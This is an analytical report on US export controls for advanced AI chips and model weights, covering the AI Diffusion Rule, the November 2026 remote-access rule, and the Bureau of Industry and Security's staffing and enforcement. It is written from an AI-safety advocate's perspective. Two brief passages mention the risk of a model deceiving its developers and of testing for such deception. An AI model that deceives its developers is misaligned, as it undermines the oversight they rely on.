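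BIS worried about terrorists with stolen model weights, non-experts making chemical or biological weapons, and Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also listed the benefits of letting the technology spread in stages. One, which a safety advocate could also have cited, was that the government would gain "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" and time to develop safeguards before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world.

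### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then made exceptions that depended on the buyer's country.

The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies could buy without a licence if they and their parent companies were based in the group and they first signed a certification. In it they promised, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controlled.

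For China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

More than a hundred countries fell in between, among them Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil. Buyers there had several ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26,900,000 each year without a licence, if the seller notified BIS. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so this came to about 1,700 chips.
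- **Ordinary licences.** BIS would presume approval until a country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then deny further applications. It could raise the cap by up to 100% for a government that gave adequate security assurances.
- **National approval.** A company could apply to become a "validated end user" in one country, with a separate allowance. This started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep such clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.
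- **Universal approval.** A company from the trusted group could get one approval to build in most of the world. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the trusted group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company's order of 5,000 H100s for a data centre would have been too big for the small-order exception, so the seller would have needed a licence. If BIS had approved it, the chips would have used up about a tenth of Malaysia's cap. A company that wanted 60,000 chips would have had to become a validated end user, and Malaysia's government would first have had to make an arrangement with the United States.

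### Security conditions for foreign data centres

A company that wanted to be a validated end user had to accept many conditions. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to vet anyone with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

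The rule also addressed the theft of models over a network. A model's weights are a very large file, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time to copy them. Data centres had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit the data leaving through each connection to what normal use required. If that limit still allowed the weights to leave through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for the risk of such theft.

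Companies would have had to count their advanced chips at each site and report the totals to BIS twice a year. Nationally approved companies would also have had to list their customers and show they could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since signals to and from a chip in another country would take longer.

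### The control on model weights

The rule's most novel part was 4E091, a new category on the bureau's control list for the weights of the most advanced AI models. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, the threshold BIS had proposed for its reporting scheme in 2024. BIS used training compute as a rough proxy for ability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

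Exporting such weights would have required a licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial for countries outside the trusted group. Companies from the trusted group could have exported weights to most countries without a licence if they met the security conditions. The control would also have covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law, such as a model above the threshold that a French company trained in Paris on Nvidia chips.

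The rule had some large exemptions. It did not control customers' access to a model over the internet, and it let American and allied companies share weights with their foreign employees in the United States. (The June 2026 order against Anthropic was stricter on both points.) The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights, because a spy would have no reason to steal a model worse than one anyone could download.

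Open-weight models, whose weights are published, were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. One benefit it named was that small research groups could use them to study safety.

There is a decent argument for exempting open weights, but the exemption left an odd gap. A company could not send the weights of a dangerous model to a customer in Warsaw without complying with the rule, yet it could post the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese army. Someone worried about terrorists getting a powerful model would find the public release much worse. Each better open-weight model would also have freed more closed models from the control.

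### Which parts served safety

The security conditions served safety best. They would have made weights harder to steal, whether the thief worked for China, for a criminal group or alone, and protecting weights is one of the advocates' four goals. Their main weakness was that they applied only abroad, so the Texas developer from the last section could have kept its weights on an ordinary office computer.

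The licences, chip counts and customer lists were meant to help the government see who could train a leading model. BIS wrote that a worldwide requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. An inspector checking compliance with a future AI agreement would need much the same information, though the rule would have collected much less of it about the United States than about other countries.

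The caps are harder to classify. They would have limited the number of places where someone could train a frontier model, which matters if more developers means more chances of a disaster. But BIS did not limit companies in the trusted group at home, which were the most likely to build the most capable models. The caps would therefore have slowed the countries least likely to be the first to produce a dangerous model. They may also have given governments such as India's a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

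Other conditions had more to do with rivalry than safety. Validated end users had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies and follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home supported American leadership, which Congress had told BIS to protect. It also had some security value, since a data centre in Ohio is probably harder for a foreign spy to enter than one in Jakarta, but it did not address the risk of a model deceiving its developers.

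### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule the day the Biden administration announced it, arguing that it would weaken American leadership in AI. Microsoft, which would have qualified for universal approval, objected later. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security standards but drop the caps, which he feared would push customers in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. A group of Republican senators made a similar argument to Lutnick in a letter that spring.

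Allies complained instead that the trusted group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected to a rule that treated parts of the single market differently. Poland, which hosts American troops, was among the countries left out.

These are reasonable objections, although the argument about Chinese suppliers depends on whether China could have made enough chips to replace American ones. The caps were also generous for most countries, since few were likely to want 50,000 H100s by 2027 and companies could ask for more through the approval schemes. Governments could still resent caps they were unlikely to reach, and the rule gave more than a hundred countries a lower status than Britain or Japan.

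### An announcement, then eighteen months of waiting

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply so that they would have time to study the rule and comment on it. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement that would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

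The delay BIS had allowed for predictability probably made the rule easier to rescind. Nobody had yet paid for the required security upgrades or won approval as a validated end user under the new scheme, so few companies had a reason to defend it.

In guidance issued that day, BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The guidance described signs that a buyer planned to divert chips. It also warned that a company might need a licence to let a Chinese customer train models on American chips if the company knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The last warning was a limited version of the control on rented computing power that followed in 2026.

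The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after its rescission was announced. The Federal Register entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still gives its effective date as 13 January 2025, and links to an item in the government's regulatory agenda that begins with "Rescinding". During that time, the written rule still required a licence for nearly every country, although officials had promised to ignore it. Morrison Foerster noted that it was unclear which parts still applied, particularly where the rule had written older BIS guidance into the regulations.

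The replacement was slow to appear. A draft leaked, and in March 2026 the administration withdrew it.

### The Chinese-subsidiary problem

Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, including a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that this requirement still applied. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified rules "that have been in place since 2023".

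NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* gives a different account, in which the government itself created an opening for these sales in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The article adds that nobody knew how many chips had gone through in the year since.

The Diffusion Rule replaced the older licence requirements for the most powerful chips with a single worldwide requirement. BIS then stopped enforcing that requirement without restoring the old text. The policy towards Chinese subsidiaries may never have changed, as the spokesperson said, but an exporter who read the regulations alongside the May 2025 announcement could well have concluded that it had. Morrison Foerster's description of the November 2026 rule supports this reading, since it lists "prior license requirements" for three groups of countries among the things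 that rule restored.

The May 2026 guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already received, and it allowed suppliers to keep servicing those chips.

For an advocate, this is a worse failure than the loss of the Diffusion Rule. New administrations sometimes scrap their predecessors' rules, but this one seems to have weakened, for about a year, a control on China that it wanted to keep.

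### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with a rule on a different subject. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, mainly concerns foreign companies that rent out American chips over the internet. As a presidential order requires, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not AI that exceeds human ability.

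Before the 2026 rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that the rule closes this route. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, finds that the rule considerably narrows, but does not quite abandon, the bureau's old position that remote use is not an export.

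BIS did this by controlling the chips and how their owner uses them, so it did not have to call the rental itself an export. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. If a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever holds the chips needs a licence for the change of use, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS will consider applications case by case.

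BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two buildings on the same network. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from that of other customers.

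Data centres that were already serving such customers above the line have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The deadline is tight because a licence decision can itself take 90 days or more. An operator that spent a month working out who owned its customers could miss it through little fault of its own.

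The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be right, but the same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its Chinese customer is running.

Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirements because of the risk of diversion, but the exemption for buyers with American headquarters lets an American cloud company build as much as it likes there. The Diffusion Rule would have let the company place no more than 7% of its total computing power in Malaysia. The company still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

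Other changes make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories to make advanced chips. BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or lowering their status in the export control system. Allies had objected to being ranked in the Diffusion Rule, and some could now be ranked again as a penalty.

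### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives its TPP of about 15,800, so a limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit allows about 330 of them. One advantage of setting the limit in TPP is that better chips do not loosen it.

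How long would 760 H100s need to train a model with 10^26 operations, the old threshold for the weight control? Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives back the cluster's speed, 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At that speed:

10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over four years.

That assumes the chips always run at their theoretical peak. At 40% of peak, which is more realistic for a long training run, it would take between ten and eleven years. Doing the work with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times, but five years is still too long for a training run. To finish in 90 days at 40% of peak, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, which is 43 times the limit.

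So a Chinese company can't quietly rent enough computing power at a single foreign data centre to train a model of that size. It can still do useful work below the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly. It would take 760 chips about five months to supply that many hours.

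A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for serving a finished model to many customers or running many small experiments.

The Malaysian data centre with 5,000 H100s shows how the two rules differ. Suppose its operator wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The Diffusion Rule would have made the chips harder to get, but its limits on rented computing power applied to training models with more than 10^26 operations, and 1,000 H100s are far too few to do that in a reasonable time. Under the November rule, 1,000 chips come to 15,800,000 TPP, so the operator must either get a licence or rent the customer only 750.

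### What advocates lost and gained

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | Needed worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and small orders | Needed for three groups of countries and five others |
| Large clusters abroad | Country caps and company allowances | No country caps |
| Computing power rented to Chinese companies | Limits aimed at training runs above 10^26 operations | Licence above about 760 H100s |
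| Model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations, with open weights exempt | No control |
| Main duties of data centres | Security standards, chip counts, yearly outside assessment | Checks on customers and their owners |
| In force? | Never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |

The biggest loss for safety is the combination of the general licence requirement for the weights of advanced models and the security standards that gave foreign data centres an incentive to protect them. An American developer can now move the weights of a dangerous model to a poorly guarded data centre in Warsaw without asking BIS. Developers have commercial reasons not to do this, but the rule would have added an outside assessor.

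Advocates also lost most of the information that the Diffusion Rule would have provided about who holds advanced chips worldwide. The government would have known roughly how many each middle-group country held and which approved companies had them. Now it will learn most about countries that it suspects of diversion or that are under an embargo.

The 2026 rule added a control on renting chips, which the Diffusion Rule had mostly left alone below the frontier. It requires operators to identify their customers and those customers' owners. This helps show who is developing advanced AI, though BIS mainly wants to know whether the customer is Chinese. The rental limit would not apply to an operator renting 50,000 chips to a reckless developer from a friendly country.

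An AI safety advocate comparing the two texts would probably prefer the more ambitious Diffusion Rule of 2025, but its benefits never materialized. The 2026 rule is narrower but achieves more because companies have to comply with it now.

### How long BIS rules last

BIS has required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. It loosened the requirement for chips like the H200 in January 2026 and made it less clear how the requirement applies to subsidiaries. After four months, BIS gave up its attempt to govern where frontier AI could develop in the rest of the world, although the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The 2024 proposal for reports on large training runs never became a rule.

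Denying chips to China has support in both parties, and most of the countries it hurts have little influence in Washington. Worldwide licensing burdened allies, American chip makers and American cloud companies, and all of them complained. The parts of the bureau's work that matter most to safety, such as monitoring friendly countries and securing American models, tend to burden the same groups.

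Publishing the Diffusion Rule a year earlier might have saved its security standards, which even Microsoft supported. Companies would have spent money on compliance and governments would have negotiated their arrangements, so a new administration might have amended the rule instead of dropping it. Earlier publication is less likely to have saved the caps, because the objections to them were about substance.

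BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, as it did the AI Diffusion Rule, and a later administration could replace it too. Companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggested that they consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds data centres together. The firm also calls some of the claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable.

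A statute would be more durable. In mid-January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would extend export controls to remote access. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, told Congress that physical controls alone let China "access our tech through the cloud". ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips to China and ask Commerce to track where chips go.

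Tracking would restore a little of the visibility lost with the Diffusion Rule. None of the bills ABC News describes would bring back the rule's security standards for model weights. Lawler's bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and the new Congress will have to start again.

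## Whether the bureau has enough staff

A rule that survives a change of president still needs staff to draft it properly, decide the licence applications it generates and catch violators. For a decade BIS has added investigators, while the unit that writes rules and decides licences stayed the same size. Since 2025 that unit has lost many of its most experienced people.

### Where the growth went

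Congress roughly doubled the bureau's funding between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, to $191 million, and the number of funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO found that 104 of the 182 new positions went to the supply-chain office, which works mostly on foreign technology in American cars rather than export controls. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, which writes the rules and decides licences, went from 217 to 218.

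At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant. Between 2024 and April 2026, its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, according to Office of Personnel Management figures reported by Transport Topics. That implies a drop from about 530 employees to about 430.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The bureau last made one in 2016, to cover fiscal 2018 to 2022, and its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017. Current officials could not explain what had happened to it, because the people who worked on it had left. They told GAO that volatile budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. In March 2024 they produced an assessment of staffing needs, but they did not give GAO the model behind it. Commerce agreed with GAO that BIS should write a proper plan, and GAO still lists that recommendation as open. Outsiders therefore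 have no good way to check whether the staffing numbers BIS requests are right.

### Writing rules

Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left by April 2026, according to a Bloomberg review that Transport Topics carried. The reporters worked from LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, so the figure is approximate. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing and nine senior officials with at least a decade at the bureau had left, and the office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

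The bureau also issued fewer rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists nine Federal Register documents between 20 January and 30 September 2025. Four updated lists of foreign companies and one corrected an earlier rule. The other four ended an exemption for some foreign-owned chip factories in China, relaxed controls on Syria, loosened firearms rules and extended the Entity List to companies partly owned by listed firms. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the bureau as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, and attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

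Issuing few rules does not prove that BIS lacks staff, since an administration that dislikes regulation may want fewer rules. The extension of the Entity List is better evidence. Transport Topics reported that career staff warned Under Secretary Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement. China cited the rule when it restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and BIS suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed the Transport Topics account, including the warning. If the account is right, BIS still had staff who could see the problem, but its leaders did not listen to them.

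A small staff can write rules, but it needs people who remember how the old rules fit together. Their job is to prevent mistakes like the gap that opened for Chinese subsidiaries in May 2025. When the bureau did issue a major chip rule in November 2026, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

### Deciding licences

BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013, 37,943 in 2023 and about 30,500 in 2025. That was about 114 applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023. If the unit had lost close to a fifth of its people by the end of 2025, it handled about 170 for each person who remained. This measure is crude, because many of those people do not decide licences, but it suggests that the fall in decisions after 2023 is about what one would expect from the fall in staff.

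The average time for a decision rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls, cited both figures in a July letter that said the bureau's work had nearly stopped. But BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so almost all of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. The 2024 figure comes from a single line in the 2025 report. Warren's letter also asked BIS for its 2024 annual report, which the law requires it to give Congress.

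Chip exporters report much longer waits. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated an average wait of 76 days for its members' exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry, and more than half of the 31 reported average waits of over 180 days.

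| Source of the figure | What it covers | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, fiscal 2023 | All licences | 38 days on average |
| BIS, 2024 | All licences | 60 days on average |
| BIS, 2025 | All licences | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | Members' chip exports to allies | 76 days on average |
| CSIS, January to March 2026 | 31 exporters, mostly of chip technology | Over 180 days on average for 56% of them |

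These figures are compatible because the bureau's average includes firearms, fracking equipment and many other goods, and covers only applications that BIS has processed. An application that has sat untouched for a year does not raise the average until BIS decides it. CSIS found signs that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until the bureau's leaders settled on a policy. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven companies. CSIS recruited its sample through trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply.

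Part of the delay may come from the under secretary. According to several people who spoke to Bloomberg, Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which earlier under secretaries rarely did. At 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 per working day, he would have about four minutes for each if he did nothing else. Hiring more licensing officers would not shorten delays at that stage.

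BIS and its defenders point out that the average processing time for licence applications in 2025 was well inside the 90-day limit, even though a shutdown closed the government for 43 days. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, that tighter control by senior officials had not caused a backlog, and that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. BIS also argues that its previous leaders approved too many licences. It counts more than 2,100 granted under President Biden for companies on the Entity List, compared with 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

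The answer about approvals is the strongest, because a bureau that examines risky sales more carefully should take longer. The answer about the 90-day limit is weaker, because the limit applies to each application, and many can exceed it even when the average does not. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. Only 30% of the companies that responded thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

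Licensing delays hold up sales to allies as well as to China, and the sales to allies keep chip companies willing to tolerate the system. Some safety advocates may not mind the delays, because a chip waiting for a licence can't be used to train a model in China, but delays don't improve the eventual decisions. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that too few of the bureau's staff understood semiconductors.

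### Catching violations

BIS has expanded its enforcement arm and wants to expand it further. By July 2026 Kessler reported 299 enforcement positions, with a budget of $122 million, and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. He still told Congress that the bureau's resources were "spread too thin", and caseload figures support this. According to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, its field agents handled 23 cases each on average, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled six to ten.

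That request was for 193 more agents, on top of about 150 criminal investigators, to bring BIS into line with the other agencies. If 150 investigators have 23 cases each, there are about 3,450 cases, and 343 investigators would have about ten each, which is barely within the FBI's range. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power will produce new cases, which would push the average above that range.

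Abroad, the bureau relies mainly on end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers. It completed 1,840 of these in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 1,033 in 2013. Its officers abroad did 88% of them. The bureau counted 12 such officers in its 2026 request, which works out to about 135 checks each, or two to three a week. The same work would come to about 65 checks each if there were 25 officials, and about 25 checks each if there were 65 officials.

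BIS made 1,786 visits after delivery, about one for every 17 applications it processed, and only 54 before deciding on a licence. The 12 officers worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, Singapore had a resident officer, but Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not.

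### The enforcement record

The bureau emphasizes the rise in total penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution from $6 million to $216 million. Indictments rose less sharply, from 112 to 162.

A few large cases account for much of the money. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay a $95 million civil penalty for supplying companies on the Entity List, nearly nine-tenths of the year's civil total. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over exports of chip-making equipment, which by itself accounts for Kessler's claim that civil penalties had already doubled again. Bosch settled for $36 million. Earlier administrations also had years with large penalties. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300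 million in April 2023, and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE faced $1.19 billion in penalties in 2017. The jump from 2024 to 2025 looks so steep partly because penalties in 2024 were unusually low.

Many of the bureau's cases have nothing to do with AI. The 65 convictions it reported for fiscal 2025 include some for smuggling firearms to Mexico, sending aircraft parts to Venezuela and exporting stolen vehicles. An advocate who supports a bigger enforcement budget is therefore asking to fund all of this work.

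In the most important chip case so far, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS was one of the lead investigators. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

A second inquiry, into the Singapore company Megaspeed, has moved slowly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce began investigating possible chip diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. BIS agents visited the site with Singaporean police that June, at least five months after the inquiry began, and any diverted chips could have been moved in that time. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month,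 and the Justice Department then took the lead. In November 2026 senior House Democrats asked Lutnick whether anyone had halted the inquiry, and gave him until 1 December to produce documents. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

### How many chips get through

BIS publishes the number of seizures, detentions and indictments, but no estimate of how many AI chips reach China illegally. The Super Micro indictment allows a rough estimate for one alleged scheme. Servers with eight recent Nvidia chips sell for very roughly $250,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 10,000 servers, containing 40,000 to 80,000 chips.

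Even the lower figure is more than the 32,500 or so H100s needed to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the alleged scheme could have supplied at least one developer with enough chips for a run of that size. But prosecutors have not yet proved their case, some of the servers may never have arrived, and the chips may have gone to many buyers. The calculation also covers only one scheme. Nobody can work out the total across all schemes from the cases BIS has caught, because the share it catches is unknown.

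The estimate shows why the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of success. One smuggling ring can move more computing power than a hundred small cases involve. A bureau short of agents that chose the right cases could therefore do better than one with 669 enforcement positions that assigned them to firearms cases.

### What Congress has provided

BIS requested $303 million for fiscal 2026. Congress gave it $235 million, a 23% increase, which the Senate Appropriations Committee described as money for enforcing export controls. President Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Enforcement's budget rose by about $36 million from its 2024 level, out of a total increase of $44 million.

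The request for fiscal 2027 is far larger, at $450 million and 1,077 positions. Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full amount, and a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide about $414 million. Neither is law, and federal agencies are running on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another temporary measure lasting until February or March. BIS will probably operate on its 2026 budget for at least the first half of fiscal 2027.

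Both chambers appear willing to fund them, so the bureau has a good chance of getting most of its new agents in 2027. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would earn "way, way more revenue" in fines than they cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The 290 agents and 23 support staff in the request would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. With about 150 investigators, the 2025 penalties come to more than $2 million per investigator, which supports Lutnick's claim, but the 2024 penalties come to only about $107,000 per investigator.

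The revenue argument could also weaken enforcement against smuggling. Large fines come from established companies with money and a reputation to protect, such as Cadence and Applied Materials, while a front company in Southeast Asia that disappears after one shipment pays nothing. If Congress comes to judge BIS by its fines, agents will have a reason to neglect front companies.

### What a safety mandate would need

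Even a fully funded BIS would lack people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. In 2025 Export Administration had 33 technical staff who helped investigators work out which controls applied to an item. Its requests for more specialists mention engineers, chemists and biologists, who would also testify in criminal trials. Identifying H200s in a seized server takes different skills from designing a test for whether a model deceives its developers.

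A safety team need not be large. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies would have to report on their training runs or clusters. If all 15 filed quarterly, BIS would receive 60 reports a year, far fewer than its 30,500 licence applications. But each report could contain red-team results that only a few specialists know how to interpret, and AI companies pay those specialists far more than the government does. To make hiring them easier, Senator Romney's 2024 bill would have exempted some of its safety office's staff from the normal civil service rules. The 2027 request includes nothing similar for BIS.

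The other safety goals would need different staff. Protecting model weights requires security experts who can tell whether a data centre would withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. Finding out who is developing advanced AI requires analysts and a working database, which is hard to build when licensing information sits in several poorly connected systems. BIS requested $3.5 million in 2025 to begin modernising its computers. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would authorise $25 million a year for this, but the money would come from the bureau's existing appropriation.

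### Could outsiders fill the gap?

Safety advocates have started lobbying for a larger bureau budget. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging Congress to approve the full $215 million increase for 2027. Because BIS is small and Congress is already sympathetic, a little outside pressure might have a large effect.

About $179 million of that increase, or 83%, is for enforcement. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts to support enforcement, and a larger sum, $20 million, for the investigations behind the President's tariffs on goods such as steel and lumber. The 2026 request was even more lopsided, with $106 million for enforcement and $6 million for engineers. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS intends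 to use the increase to investigate violations and pursue criminal penalties. That should please advocates who mainly want to stop smuggling, but those who want a more expert bureau would have to persuade Congress to reserve some of the money for licensing officers and technical staff, which CSIS also recommends.

Universities and some non-profit organisations could also lend experts to BIS under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets them assign staff temporarily to federal agencies. A few chip engineers on loan could help with the shortage of semiconductor knowledge that exporters complain about. Outside specialists can also comment on emerging technologies through BIS's technical advisory committees. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill from June that includes such committees in its licensing reforms. Both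 routes risk conflicts of interest, because many people who understand advanced chips have worked for the companies that sell them.

Part of the bureau's trouble is that experienced people left or its leaders pushed them out, which money and borrowed experts are less suited to fix. Its headcount was down 19% only months after Congress had raised its budget by 23%. A chip engineer on loan to Export Administration could still help by telling a licensing officer in an afternoon what might otherwise take a week to find out, though the application might then wait months for Kessler. A specialist in testing models would have less to do, because BIS leaves that work to CAISI and almost none of its licence applications call for it.

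## Pressure from industry and the White House

More money and staff would not help BIS keep an export control that the President wanted to drop. The case for an alliance depends on the bureau's ability to maintain controls under both political and commercial pressure. Since 2025 it has repeatedly failed to maintain them when the White House or its own Commerce Secretary opposed them. The evidence that it serves the chip industry is weaker, although Nvidia has won several concessions by appealing to officials above the bureau.

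### Capture, political direction and consultation

BIS may make a lenient decision that helps a company for reasons other than corporate influence, which critics tend to blame whenever BIS is lenient. The remedy for such a decision depends on the motive behind it.

Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. BIS faced this complaint before the present administration. In 2023 the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee accused it of "too often" putting the commercial interests of single companies before national security, according to the business magazine The Wire China. Good evidence of capture would be a decision that helped a company, went against the wishes of the President and the other departments, and rested only on the company's own arguments. Reluctance to punish large firms would also be evidence.

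Political direction means that elected leaders or their appointees overrule the agency for trade or diplomatic ends. Decisions made this way would probably follow the timetable of negotiations, and some would hurt companies. In May 2025, for example, the administration restricted exports of chip-design software to China in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths. It lifted the restrictions in July, after China agreed to resume some rare earth sales. The Wire China reported that officials drafted the restrictions without BIS staff. Capture is a poor explanation for them, because American sellers of the software stood to lose business.

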